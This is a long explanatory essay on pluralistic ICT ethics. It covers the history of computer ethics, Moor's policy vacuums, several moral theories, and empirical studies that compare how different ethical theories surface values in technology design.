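# Pluralistic Ethics of Information and Communication Technology: Analysing Emerging Technologies Without a Single Moral Theory

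## What is the ethics of ICT, and what does it mean to make it pluralistic?

Information and communication technology (ICT) includes computers, networks, software and the systems people build on them. The ethics of ICT is a branch of applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with practical fields such as medicine and business. People in the field study how these technologies help and harm people, and what users, engineers, companies and governments ought to do about it. Typical topics are privacy, software ownership, the duties of computing professionals, and unequal access to information.

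Scholars first called the ethics of ICT "computer ethics", then "information ethics", and some now prefer "digital ethics". Müller, in *The History of Digital Ethics*, points out that the oldest name made sense while a computer was a big, visible box, but less sense once processors were hidden inside other devices. Stahl and Flick, in *ETICA Workshop on Computer Ethics*, used "ICT ethics" to match the vocabulary of the European Union (EU) programme that funded their research.

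### How the field began

Moral questions about electronic computers are roughly as old as the machines themselves. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped to develop them during the Second World War and expected a second industrial revolution to follow. In *Cybernetics* (1948) and *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he wrote about unemployment, security and the responsibilities of people who work with computers. Terrell Bynum treats him as the founder of the field in *Computer and Information Ethics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although Wiener never named the field and many of his contemporaries thought him eccentric.

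Walter Maner coined the term "computer ethics" in 1976, while teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University. He had noticed that cases often became harder, or changed in kind, when they involved a computer, and he proposed a separate field for problems that computers had aggravated, transformed or created. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) recalled how hard it had been to convince anyone that the phrase was not an oxymoron.

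In *Computer Ethics* (1985), the first major textbook in the field, his colleague Deborah Johnson argued that computers changed old moral problems but did not create wholly new ones. Maner replied with cases for which he could find no good comparison outside computing. In one, a hospital computer system in Washington broke down on 19 September 1989 because it counted the days since the start of 1900 in a unit of storage that could hold no number above 32,767. Maner granted that a car's mileage counter also runs out of digits, but pointed out that the car keeps going. The case is better evidence of a new kind of failure than of a new kind of wrong, since a hospital's duty to protect its patients is much older than its computers. The disagreement still matters for method, because if Johnson was right, analysts might manage with the moral theories they already had, whereas Maner thought they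 would have to find new values and principles.

### Moor's policy vacuum

Also in 1985, the philosopher James Moor explained in *What Is Computer Ethics?* why computers raise so many moral questions. He argued that computers are logically malleable, meaning that people can shape them to do anything that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Computers therefore keep making new actions possible, and often there are no rules for these actions or the existing rules fit them badly. Moor called this gap a policy vacuum, using "policy" to mean a person's own rules of conduct as well as a society's.

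Moor's example is the protection of computer programs. Lawmakers must first decide what a program is. If it is an idea, like an algorithm, perhaps nobody can own it. If it is the expression of an idea, the traditional protection is copyright, and if it is a process, a patent. They must also decide whether the machine-readable version of a program is a copy of the human-readable one. Moor called this confusion a conceptual muddle. He thought it usually prevents people from applying a moral theory mechanically, because they cannot apply a principle about property until they know what the property is. The concept they choose also determines some of the facts, such as when two programs count as the same program.

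Not every misdeed with a computer is of this kind. A burglar who steals office computers, for example, breaks clear rules. Moor still relied on moral theory for the categories people use to compare policies, such as rights and impartiality, and he added that people find out what they value in making the comparison.

Maner agreed that policy vacuums were reason enough for a separate field, but he had two reservations. Vacuums are temporary, so the field's subject would keep changing. He also wrote that practical problems may arise mainly where existing policy frameworks clash, in which case writing more policy will not solve them. This second reservation bears directly on pluralism, because choosing between two rules that both have merit is different from writing a rule where none exists.

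### Four moral theories

Four theories recur in the field. One invented case will illustrate all of them: an employer wants software that reads staff email to catch leaks of customer data.

Utilitarians, whose best-known early spokesmen were Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, judge a decision by its consequences. According to Stahl's *Teaching Ethical Reflexivity in Information Systems*, they compare the total benefit and harm of each option and choose the one with the best balance. In the email case, they would weigh the leaks the software prevents against the stress and mistrust it causes.

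Kantian ethics comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who judged an action by the principle on which the agent acts. His test, the categorical imperative, is whether the agent could want everyone to act on the same principle. Another version forbids treating people merely as means. Kant thought that reason itself requires this, so immoral action is "thereby irrational", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*. A Kantian would ask whether the employer is using the staff merely as a means to data security, especially if they do not know about the software.

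Virtue ethicists, who draw on Plato and Aristotle in the West and Confucius and Mencius in the East, focus on character. They ask what an honest and fair employer would do, and they rely on practical wisdom, the ability to recognise which features of a situation matter. They also consider consequences and rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), any plausible moral theory addresses consequences, rules and virtues, and theories differ in which they treat as basic.

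The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed discourse ethics. He held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it in a practical discourse, an argument that anyone able to speak may join, in which anyone may question any claim and no one is coerced. The employer's rule would therefore be valid only if staff and customers could accept it after such a debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* traces how he revised the principle and its justification over the years, but the basic idea stayed the same.

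Stahl notes that people who reason from different moral theories may reach conflicting recommendations. One response is to choose a theory and stay with it. Pluralists take other approaches, and they do not all mean the same thing by "pluralism".

### Three meanings of pluralism

Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values, perhaps including liberty, friendship and happiness, and that these do not reduce to one another or to a single underlying value. Monists hold that there is only one basic value. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), observes that almost everyone, including monists, agrees that many different things are good. A monist utilitarian will call friendship and knowledge good, but only because they contribute to well-being. The dispute is therefore about whether there is more than one basic value.

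Jeroen van den Hoven, in *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*, argues that ICT ethics needs pluralism at that basic level. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who distinguished five types of value: utility, general rights, special obligations to particular people, commitment to one's own projects, and perfectionist ends (ideals of human excellence). Van den Hoven also cites Moor's later list of core values, such as life, health, security and knowledge, that every community needs to survive. The list supports value pluralism less strongly than van den Hoven suggests, because a monist could accept every item on it and add that they all matter for the sake of well-being.

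Theoretical pluralism is a way of arguing in which an analyst draws on utilitarian, Kantian and other arguments wherever they help, without adopting any of the theories as the whole truth. Van den Hoven derives the practice from value pluralism. If there are several values, and each theory was built around one of them, then different theories may capture different morally relevant aspects of a case. But an analyst can argue this way without accepting value pluralism, because she may believe that one theory is correct and be unsure which. Even a convinced monist can have reason to think in pluralist terms because, as Mason explains, the standard that makes an action right need not be the best procedure for reaching a decision.

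Descriptive pluralism, a rule for collecting ethical issues, comes from ETICA, a project on emerging ICT that the European Commission funded from 2009 to 2011. An ethical issue here is a feature or effect of a technology that bears on a moral value, whether or not anyone has judged it right or wrong. Stahl and Flick explain that the researchers reviewed the literature without starting from a theory, and accepted as ethical issues whatever its authors presented as such. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research-results website, the project used this approach only in its initial stages, when the task was to determine what the issues were.

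A person can follow this rule and reject value pluralism. For example, a researcher who believes that happiness is the only basic value might list the ethical issues of affective computing, technology that recognises or simulates human emotions. She includes privacy, manipulation and personal identity because the authors she reads worry about them, although she thinks privacy matters only because people are unhappier without it. She has not contradicted herself, since the list records what people have raised as issues and leaves open what is ultimately valuable. Someone else might believe in many basic values but distrust the rule because published authors overlook some of them. A long list of issues is therefore not in itself evidence for value pluralism.

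None of these positions amounts to relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a culture or a person. A pluralist can consistently hold, as Weinstock (1998) does in *Moral pluralism*, that reason limits what can count as a moral value.

### Why emerging technologies are harder to assess

Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, calls a technology emerging when it is new, innovative, still in development and expected to have a large social and economic impact. He contrasts emerging technologies with entrenched ones, such as the car, antibiotics and radio, whose uses and effects are familiar. Someone assessing the car can study accidents, pollution and the layout of cities, but someone assessing a technology still in the laboratory has to conjecture which products will come out of it, who will use them and for what.

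The conjecture is especially uncertain for ICT because the same machine can serve so many purposes. Moor illustrates this with American elections. Officials had used computers for years to count votes. Then television networks began using them to project results, and in the 1984 presidential election they announced the winner while people were still voting in more than half of the states. The question changed from how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election to what a fair election is if some people know the outcome before they vote. An assessor with only the plans of a vote-counting machine could have checked its accuracy and security without thinking of this second question.

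As Brey points out, fundamental changes to a technology's design are very hard to make once companies have spent billions on developing it in a particular way and society has adapted to it. Waiting until the uses are known therefore leaves the assessor little room to act, but while the design is still open she has few facts to go on.

An ethicist can avoid guesswork by considering only what the technology already involves, such as a process that cannot run without producing a toxic by-product. Brey regards such judgements as reliable, but they cover only a small set of issues. To find more, she has to forecast, and forecasts are more trustworthy for the next one to five years than for thirty years ahead. ETICA focused on technologies likely to matter socially and economically within 10 to 15 years, because its researchers reasoned that anything in wide use by then would already be in the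 early stages of research and development. In its summary, CORDIS acknowledges that the predictions may be wrong and that the researchers may have overlooked the most important technologies, but argues that limited knowledge is still better than waiting passively for events. This is a reasonable case for using foresight to prompt discussion, but it does not justify treating any single prediction as settled.

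This uncertainty gives an analyst a practical reason to consider many values. If she does not know what people will do with a device, she does not know which values they will affect, and working from a single theory would decide in advance what she looks for. The drawback is a long list of issues in no particular order. A regulator cannot tell from it which issue is the most serious, or what to do when protecting one value means giving up part of another. Anyone who wants to practise the ethics of ICT pluralistically therefore has to ask what pluralism lets an analyst see that she would otherwise miss, and how to decide what to do once she has seen it.

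## Why not analyse a technology with one ethical theory?

With a single theory, an analyst would know in advance which features of a technology to look for and how to choose when they conflict. In a 2010 chapter, Van den Hoven argues that the analyst would also misjudge many technologies, because each theory covers only part of what matters about them. His argument moves from a claim about values to a claim about method, so a reader can accept some of its steps and reject others.

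He begins with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's observation that human beings can confer value on almost anything. They also value the same thing in different ways. One person may care about a messaging service because it keeps her in touch with her family, and another because he earns his living through it. People value ICT in unusually many ways because they use the same machines for so many purposes. Introducing ICT into a practice such as health care or education also changes the practice itself.

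### Nagel's five types of value

Van den Hoven takes his account of how values differ from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *The Fragmentation of Value*, a reply to Stephen Toulmin's paper about the conflicting claims on doctors and other professionals, Nagel (1977) distinguished practical conflicts from merely difficult decisions. A doctor who does not know whether chemotherapy or surgery will work better has a difficult decision, but more evidence would settle it. In a practical conflict, she may know what each option will lead to and still be unable to combine the reasons for and against into one evaluation. She cannot even call the reasons evenly balanced, because that would require quantities she can compare.

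Nagel describes a conflict between a patient's interests and medical research that serves future patients. A version with computers can illustrate his five types of value. Suppose a research team asks a doctor for her patients' records to build a database on a rare disease. The database may save lives, which gives it utility. Her patients, like everyone, have a general right to decide who reads about their bodies. She also has a special obligation to them because she promised them confidentiality. She has studied the disease for twenty years, so the research is one of her own projects. Finally, understanding the disease would be a fine achievement even if no treatment followed, which makes it a perfectionist end. Even with a better forecast of how many lives the database might save, she would still have to judge how much her promise counts against those lives.

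Van den Hoven argues that each tradition in the history of ethics picked out one type of value and then played down the others, reduced them to its own or dropped them. His examples of such master values are human dignity, utility, self-interest and human flourishing. Reduction is the most common of these approaches. A utilitarian, for example, says the doctor's promise matters because of the benefits of trust between doctors and patients, while a Kantian derives its importance from a principle that binds everyone. Van den Hoven objects that belief in one master value is too narrow a view of moral problems, and that applied ethicists above all should avoid it if they want to be useful in technology assessment and public policy.

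Van den Hoven then argues that no type of value always prevails. People can judge an action by its results or by its motives, and they can look at a situation from their own position or from an impartial one. He holds that these points of view are equally valid, other things being equal, and concludes that neither consequences nor a single principle of duty can be all that counts. This is the weakest step in the argument. A utilitarian can accept, as a fact about psychology, that people move between points of view and still maintain that only the impartial view determines what is right. To rule this out, he would need to show that the views are equally valid, but he gives no argument for this beyond pointing to the variety of human life.

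He also gives one type of value general priority over another. He writes that ideals of personal conduct, such as those about sexual matters or hygiene, certainly give way when they conflict with general rights or utility. Nagel was more cautious about priorities. He thought that even if one value usually comes before another, a large amount of the lesser value will outweigh a small amount of the greater.

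### Ultra-violent computer games

Van den Hoven's main test case is a group of computer games, including *Grand Theft Auto* and *Manhunt*, in which players do things like run extermination camps, kill people for snuff films and score points by driving over pedestrians. Many parents feel that something is wrong with playing these games, and he asks which theory can explain what it is.

A utilitarian objects to acts that cause suffering, but the characters in a video game do not suffer. John Stuart Mill allowed that harmless acts might be wrong if they gave offence, but friends who play in secret offend nobody. The utilitarian can still predict that players will go on to treat real people worse. In 2010, van den Hoven found no conclusive evidence for this and compared the question to the long dispute over violent films. A statistical link would not show that the games caused the violence. Even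 if researchers proved that games made a small percentage of players violent, the utilitarian would have to weigh that occasional violence against the enjoyment of millions.

Kantians have as much trouble. The player uses nobody as a mere means, and he can want everyone to play every day without contradicting himself. Van den Hoven considers two ways to extend the theory. Kant thought that animals lack moral standing because they are not rational, but he condemned cruelty to them because it corrupts a person's character and makes cruelty to human beings more likely. A Kantian could argue the same way about virtual people, but he would then rely on the utilitarian's unproven prediction. He could instead appeal to the duty Kant thought people have to cultivate their own moral capacities. Someone who rehearses killing with no artistic or educational purpose would fail to respect the humanity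 in himself. This argument does not depend on what the player does later, but much idle entertainment also cultivates nothing, so the Kantian still has to explain why pretended cruelty is worse.

The philosopher Matt McCormick gave an Aristotelian answer in 2001. He argued that neither utilitarians nor Kantians can show what is wrong with the games, and that the real objection is to the character a player forms by taking part in simulated cruelty and excess. A related account goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who gave fellow feeling a central place in moral judgement. Following Hume, Wonderly argued in 2008 that violent games impair empathy and that research supports this. Van den Hoven finds the Aristotelian and Humean accounts the most promising. It seems objectionable to him that the player spends hours identifying with a character whose state of mind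 resembles a real torturer's, and earns points for it.

He criticises these two accounts less than the utilitarian one. Whether playing forms a bad character or dulls empathy is also a question of cause and effect, and the Humean account is only as strong as the research behind it. An Aristotelian can avoid the question by saying that enjoying pretended cruelty is already a vice, whatever its effects, but then has to explain why an actor who enjoys playing a murderer is not vicious too.

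A utilitarian may also reject the test. She can say that if nobody suffers, the parents are mistaken and there is nothing for a theory to explain. The example counts against her only if the parents' unease is justified. Van den Hoven expects a good account to explain the unease but does not show that it is justified. Pluralists and monists often disagree about how far a theory may overrule a common moral reaction.

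If researchers established that players do become violent, van den Hoven expects that people would stop worrying about the players' characters and turn to a "straightforward utilitarian account". Which theory fits best would then depend on facts that nobody yet has, and an analyst who had chosen a theory in advance would look for the wrong thing in one case or the other. This is a serious difficulty with technologies still in development, because so many facts about them are missing.

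But proof of violence would not refute the Aristotelian account, and would tend to confirm that the games had made people cruel. Someone who believes in several types of value should say the analyst now has two reasons for concern instead of one. Van den Hoven's prediction is more plausible as a remark about public policy, since a government can more easily justify restricting a game that leads to assaults than one that coarsens its players.

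### Privacy in several vocabularies

Van den Hoven also defends conceptual pluralism, a view about the language people use to describe moral problems. He takes the idea from the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ludwig Wittgenstein had called mathematics a motley, a mixture of many different practices, and Putnam called ethics a motley squared. People use moral language to praise and blame, state rights, describe characters, compare costs and work out what obligations imply. Putnam denied that any one of these ways of talking could describe the whole of morality.

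Van den Hoven uses privacy as his example. People explain its importance in terms of autonomy, intimacy, human rights, the duties of professionals, or costs and benefits. The wrongs called privacy violations are just as varied, and he lists physical assault, theft, discrimination, economic disadvantage and loss of moral autonomy. The table below applies five of these explanations to an invented case in which a clinic sells its appointment records to an advertising firm.

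| Vocabulary | What is wrong with the sale | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Patients lose control over what strangers know about them | The clinic asks for consent and accepts a refusal |
| Intimacy | A woman can no longer choose whom to tell first about her pregnancy | The clinic keeps sensitive appointments out of any shared file |
| Rights | The clinic breaches a claim that every person has | Patients can sue, even without a financial loss |
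| Professional duty | Doctors betray people who confided in them | The profession disciplines doctors who take part |
| Cost | Patients lose more than the clinic earns | A fine makes the sale unprofitable |

The sale is wrong under all five vocabularies, but they lead to different remedies. Genuine consent would remove the complaint about autonomy, but the complaint about professional duty might remain, because patients may agree out of trust to things their doctor should not have asked of them. The vocabularies can also lead to different conclusions about whether anything is wrong. If a clerk reads a neighbour's file out of curiosity and tells nobody, an analyst who counts only costs will find almost none, while one who considers rights or professional duty will find a clear violation. A company that hired only the cost analyst would therefore be unlikely to restrict which files its clerks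 can open.

This part of van den Hoven's case is stronger than his claim about values, because a monist can use all five vocabularies too. Putnam went further and denied that one vocabulary could ever be sufficient. The clinic example shows only that an analyst who begins with a single vocabulary is likely to miss something.

### Mill and Hare on secondary principles

Utilitarians had an answer to value pluralism long before anyone applied it to computers. Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, held that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends, but he also insisted that people desire virtue, music and health for their own sake, and are right to. He explained that a thing can begin as a means to happiness and become part of it. His clearest example is money. Nobody would want it if it bought nothing, but some people come to want it more than anything it can buy. A utilitarian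 can say the same about privacy. People first want it because exposure is dangerous or embarrassing, and later they mind an intrusion even when it does them no further harm.

This makes utilitarianism much less narrow than van den Hoven suggests, but it is then unclear whether Mill's happiness is still one value. He called it "a concrete whole" and said that virtue, music and health are among its parts. He also thought that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others, and that people who know both kinds would not exchange the higher for any quantity of the lower. Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that on one reading Mill therefore has at least two basic values. She also reports the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument that monists face a dilemma, because a simpler account of the good has more trouble explaining complicated choices, while a more complex account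 is closer to pluralism.

Mill's other reply was that people should normally decide by following secondary principles, such as the rule against lying, which humanity has worked out from long experience of what makes people happy. He compared the principle of utility to a traveller's destination, and said that knowing the destination does not rule out using signposts on the way. He also compared it to the astronomy that sailors depend on. They do not calculate the positions of the stars at sea, because they carry an almanac with the calculations already done. Mill thought people need to go back to the principle of utility only when secondary principles conflict.

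R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century British utilitarian, developed this idea into a theory of two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have learned to feel strongly about. At the critical level, they ask which principles would be best for people to have, giving equal weight to the equal preferences of everyone affected. Each person moves between the two levels as the situation requires.

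The difference matters because a principle that is good to follow can be bad to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of adultery. A principle that permits it when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a ban if people applied it honestly. But people deceive themselves about the state of their marriages, so a simple ban may do more good as the principle they actually hold. A utilitarian could similarly defend a strict rule against reading employees' private messages. She may believe that some secret searches would be justified, but that managers allowed to search "when necessary" would do so too often.

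Hare explained rights in these terms in his reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie in Frey's *Utility and Rights* (1984). He imagined a man with an intense desire for a woman who only mildly prefers to refuse him. Comparing the strength of their desires would seem to favour the man, yet Hare agreed that she has a right to refuse and that the law should protect it. He reasoned that everyone's interests, counted equally, are best served when people generally accept principles that give such rights. Mackie took rights as his starting point, and Hare remarked that his own principles could well be the same as Mackie's. If so, a utilitarian and a rights theorist could give a software designer the same instructions.

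Hare came to avoid the common phrase "rules of thumb" for such principles, because people drop a rule of thumb as soon as it seems unhelpful, so it gives little protection against temptation. He wanted principles that people would feel bad about breaking even when they had good reason to. Bernard Williams, a British critic of utilitarianism, doubted that anyone could combine the two levels. He argued that someone outraged by a betrayal sees the betrayal itself as bad, and cannot at the same time see the outrage as just a means of satisfying preferences. Hare replied that a commander in battle can think about tactical details and the aim of victory together. The analogy does not quite answer the objection, because the commander thinks of the details as serving victory, whereas the outraged person does not think of loyalty as serving anything.

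Emerging technology creates a further difficulty for two-level theories. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, and that people often have no ready-made rule at all. They would then have to turn to critical thinking very often. Moor's policy vacuums, the gaps that open when computers make new actions possible, are cases where no ready-made rule exists. Mill's almanac records past experience, and nobody has long experience of a technology that is still in the laboratory. Nor can anyone consult people who have experienced both of two pleasures if one of them does not yet exist. The utilitarian would have to apply her first principle directly, without the forecast of the technology's total effect on happiness that this requires.

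### Consistency

Monists also argue that relying on a single theory makes moral judgements more consistent. Mill thought that there should be either one principle at the root of morality or a fixed order of precedence among several. Without one of these, he argued, there is "no common umpire" between conflicting duties, and people are free to follow their own desires and partialities. For example, a committee might approve monitoring software in one hospital because it protects patients, and reject the same software in another because it invades the privacy of the staff. Each decision appeals to a value on the committee's list, so checking the decisions against the list would not reveal the inconsistency.

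Blum (2023) presents a more general version of the argument in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*. Monists say that if there are several basic values and nothing more basic to compare them by, it is hard to see how anyone could rationally choose between them. If there is only one, the choice depends on which option contains more of it.

Van den Hoven accepts that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect, which answers part of this objection. He uses Hare's example that nobody can consistently call room 13 nice and deny that room 12 is nice if the rooms are alike in all relevant respects. The committee would therefore have to point to a relevant difference between the hospitals or change one of its decisions. But it could satisfy this requirement by approving the software in both hospitals or by rejecting it in both. The requirement makes a pluralist's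 decisions consistent but doesn't determine what they should be, whereas a monist's principle is supposed to do both. Nagel doubted that any general principle could do both, and thought that people may resolve particular conflicts without being able to state one. For similar reasons, van den Hoven's *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology* recommends wide reflective equilibrium, a way of bringing principles and judgements into agreement.

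The monist's advantage is also smaller in practice than in theory. The utilitarian who assessed the violent games had a single measure but still could not say whether occasional violence outweighed the pleasure of millions. Two utilitarians with different estimates would reach opposite conclusions, and both would be reasoning consistently. Williams also questioned whether two considerations need a common measure before anyone can weigh them. He pointed out that people weigh beauty against expense without treating both as examples of some third thing.

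Pluralists also argue from regret. Blum gives the example of a mayor who rightly decides to build a highway through a forest to relieve congestion, but still regrets the loss of the forest. If the options differed only in how much of one value they offered, it is hard to see what she would have to regret, since she chose the larger amount. Mason discusses a reply from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Someone who can give five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another should choose the ten, but can reasonably be sorry that the first person gets nothing. Mason objects that this explains regret for a person's loss but not the feeling that something of moral importance has gone. The mayor's case therefore favours pluralism somewhat, though a monist can consistently regard the mayor's feeling as ordinary sadness.

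### Floridi's information ethics

The utilitarian, Kantian, Aristotelian and Humean traditions all predate computers, so a critic of pluralism might blame their failures on their age and propose a single new theory for ICT. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has developed one, which he calls information ethics. As van den Hoven describes it, Floridi treats information as the basic constituent of reality, so people and computer files are both informational entities, which have moral significance and deserve respect. On this theory, moral wrong consists mainly in entropy, by which Floridi means the destruction, damage or vandalism of such entities and their environments, not the quantity that physicists measure. The task of computer ethics is to find out what increases entropy and what counteracts it.

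The theory is attractive for analysing ICT because it lets an analyst ask the same question about a computer virus, a forged document and a polluted river. She can also consider damage that no human being has noticed, which a utilitarian looking for suffering would miss. The theory applies outside ICT as well, and van den Hoven says that analysts can make it more specific for particular fields. Miguel Sicart has used it to tackle problems in computer game design.

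It is less clear how information ethics would handle the two examples above. A leaked medical record is intact and now exists in more copies, so an information ethicist cannot say that the leak destroyed information. She has to argue that it damaged the patient, considered as an informational entity. That is a possible view, but her reasons for it would probably be the familiar ones about autonomy and trust. When a patient asks a hospital to delete her record, the deletion destroys an information object, and most people would think the hospital right to comply. The information ethicist must therefore give the patient more weight than the record. A character who dies in a violent game returns when the player starts again, so it is uncertain whether the game causes any lasting damage. If the harm is to the player, the explanation is again about moral character or empathy.

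Floridi may still be right that all these harms are fundamentally informational. But an analyst who used his theory would have to decide which entities matter more in a conflict, and she would need the terms of older theories to explain her decision. Van den Hoven does not reject information ethics, but he says its supporters have yet to show how it applies to practical problems in ICT and what it explains that traditional theories do not.

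### What a monist can accept

A convinced monist can therefore agree with van den Hoven about method while rejecting his view of value. A utilitarian assessing the clinic's sale needs to know everything about it that will make people unhappy. Patients are often unhappy because they feel betrayed or think their rights were ignored, and she will find this out sooner by looking for betrayals and violated rights than by looking only for bad consequences. A Kantian has to describe an action before he can test the principle behind it, and the vocabularies offer him descriptions he might not have thought of. The information ethicist needs to know which entities an intrusion damages.

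Only the practical step of the argument holds up, whether there is one basic value or several. An analyst should describe a new technology in several moral vocabularies before she judges it, because she does not know in advance which will pick out the important features. The case of violent games supports this, since the relevant considerations there change with the evidence. So does the case of the clerk who reads a neighbour's file.

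For the same reason, the practical argument cannot prove that value pluralism is true. The main evidence for pluralism in this debate is that people's values seem to differ in kind and that people sometimes regret correct decisions. Monists such as Mill and Hare can explain much of this evidence, though perhaps not all of it. The practical argument also leaves open how many vocabularies an analyst needs, and van den Hoven does not test whether people who use several notice more than people who use one. Other researchers have tried to test this by experiment.

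## Do several theories reveal more than one?

Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, tested a version of van den Hoven's practical argument with 71 master's students in information systems. They concluded that utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology (the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's) each brought out values that the others tended to miss. Their figures support this, but the theories may not be the only reason for the additional values.

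### An experiment with 71 students

In the first semester, 24 students examined a smart teddy bear for children and 12 examined an app for bicycle couriers who deliver restaurant food. Both products were fictitious. The next semester, 35 students in 18 teams examined a telemedicine platform that a real start-up was developing. It lets patients have a video consultation with a general practitioner, who then refers them to specialists.

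After about six hours of lectures on the three theories, the students answered one question per theory, always in the same order. For utilitarianism, they listed every consequence they could imagine if many people used the product. For virtue ethics, they considered which virtues or vices it might encourage. For deontology, they considered which of their own maxims it would support or harm, counting only those they would want as universal laws. They also named the value behind each answer.

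Two coders then sorted the answers under common labels. For example, they put a bear that shares a child's data under harm to privacy. Their agreement was 0.69 for the bear and 0.65 for the courier app, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they settled their differences by discussion. They counted 1,264 ideas about values and 113 different values. Of the 113 values, 25 were intrinsic (good in themselves, such as health), 41 were instrumental (good for something else, such as ease of use) and 47 were virtues.

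*The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023), a companion paper on the same students, also reports how many new ideas each theory added, excluding ideas the same person or team had already mentioned. The table combines both sets of results.

| Theory, in the order used | Value ideas | Different values | New ideas per person or team | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 583 | 78 | 9.33 | Instrumental values (47%) |
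| Virtue ethics | 386 | 79 | 5.94 | Virtues (66%) |
| Deontology | 295 | 74 | 2.50 | Intrinsic values (57%) |

The number of different values students found is the best evidence for using several theories. With any one theory, the students as a group missed about a third of the 113 values. With utilitarianism, they had the most ideas and were best at finding economic and technical values such as efficiency and IT security, but they also raised the most familiar concerns. For every product, at least a third of the participants mentioned health, privacy and profit. Virtue ethics led students to wonder whether a child who always has a digital companion will lose courage, and whether long video sessions will make doctors more considerate. Under deontology, students often named freedom and equality, which they seldom mentioned otherwise.

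Deontology added the least because students repeated themselves. They had about 5.5 deontological ideas per person or team, and more than half of these had already come up. For each product, over half of the participants named privacy as a duty, often after listing it as a consequence. Bednar and Spiekermann suspect that some students mistook current public concerns for universal principles.

Participants also used deontology last, when they had the most earlier ideas to repeat. Bednar and Spiekermann chose this order after two pilot studies. In one, students used deontology second and still had the fewest ideas with it. In the other, different people used different theories, and utilitarianism again produced the most ideas, followed by virtue ethics and then deontology. The order of use therefore does not explain the whole ranking, though it probably widened the gaps.

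The wording of the questions explains some of the differences too. Students found 44 of the 47 virtues in the virtue-ethical analysis, which asked them to list virtues and vices. The result is still useful, because virtues made up only about 6% of the ideas in the utilitarian analysis, even though a change in someone's character is also a consequence. People evidently do not think much about character unless someone asks them to. But a designer could ask about character without knowing virtue ethics.

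### Comparison with lists and product plans

Many companies and public bodies give engineers a ready-made list of values. Bednar and Spiekermann compared their results with a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found 11 common themes, such as transparency, privacy and solidarity, in 84 documents on AI ethics. The students' values covered all 11 themes for every product, except that nobody mentioned transparency for the teddy bear or environmental sustainability for the telemedicine platform. The students also raised many values that the themes leave out, such as patience and the relationship between parent and child.

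This comparison gives the theories an advantage. The themes are 11 broad headings from documents about AI, while the coders sorted the students' ideas under 113 narrow labels. More importantly, no students worked from the list of themes. It would at least have reminded them to ask about transparency in a toy that may contain a camera and a microphone.

Before they learned the theories, the students had also drawn up a product roadmap, a plan of features based on technology, competitors and customers' needs. Bednar and Spiekermann report that the roadmaps contained an average of 5.4 value ideas and no harmful effects. The ethical analyses added 17.8 new value ideas and about 10 harmful effects. This result matters for companies that plan only with roadmaps, but the roadmap task was about features and competitors, whereas the utilitarian task was explicitly to identify benefits and harms. Comparing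 ethical analysis with ordinary product planning also cannot show whether three theories are better than one.

Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that about half of the value ideas under each theory concerned the well-being or development of individuals, while only 10.5% of all the ideas concerned social values and 1.1% the environment. They could not tell whether their instructions or the theories were responsible. Either way, several theories can overlook the same values, and adding more theories from the same tradition may not help. They suggest trying Confucian and Buddhist ethics, and repeating the exercise with experienced professionals. They also warn that they did not randomise the order of the tasks, and that they measured how many ideas people had and how unusual these were, but not how useful.

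### ChatGPT from four perspectives

In 2024, four Dutch applied researchers did a similar analysis without test participants. They examined ChatGPT against seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group had published in 2019, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. They considered each requirement from up to four perspectives.

They used consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, to point out that journalists could work faster with ChatGPT but that employers might then cut jobs. They also considered the harm to Kenyan workers who had earned less than two dollars an hour making its output less toxic. Using duty ethics, they identified rights and obligations, such as a person's right to have her data corrected and a company's obligation to offer redress.

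Relational ethics starts from people's dependence on one another. Using it, the researchers discussed how only a few American and Chinese organisations own such systems, and how easily users attribute human feelings to a chatbot. With virtue ethics, they asked whether people who rely uncritically on the chatbot's answers become less honest, and recommended a middle course between slavish use and refusing to use it.

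This was an analysis of an early system. One of its examples of unreliability, an answer praising the benefits of eating glass, dates from 2022 and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The points about ownership and labour depend less on which version is analysed.

The researchers acknowledged that many of their topics had already appeared in earlier surveys, including one by Stahl and Eke. They thought the advantage of their approach was that it was systematic and drew attention to relational and virtue ethics, which they had seldom heard colleagues use in industry projects. This benefit is plausible, but they did not measure it. Their starting point, the expert group's seven requirements, also influenced which perspective seemed most useful. Duty ethics was relevant to all seven, which did not surprise them because the group had drawn on law.

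### Newer studies, and what counts as a theory

In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) divided 45 science and engineering undergraduates into 15 groups of three. Each group talked with three AI agents, built on the language model GPT-4o, about a smart lens with a tiny camera that augments memory, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. One agent represented care ethics and raised concerns about people who might be left out. A deontological agent stressed duties and worst cases, and a pragmatic agent focused on feasibility.

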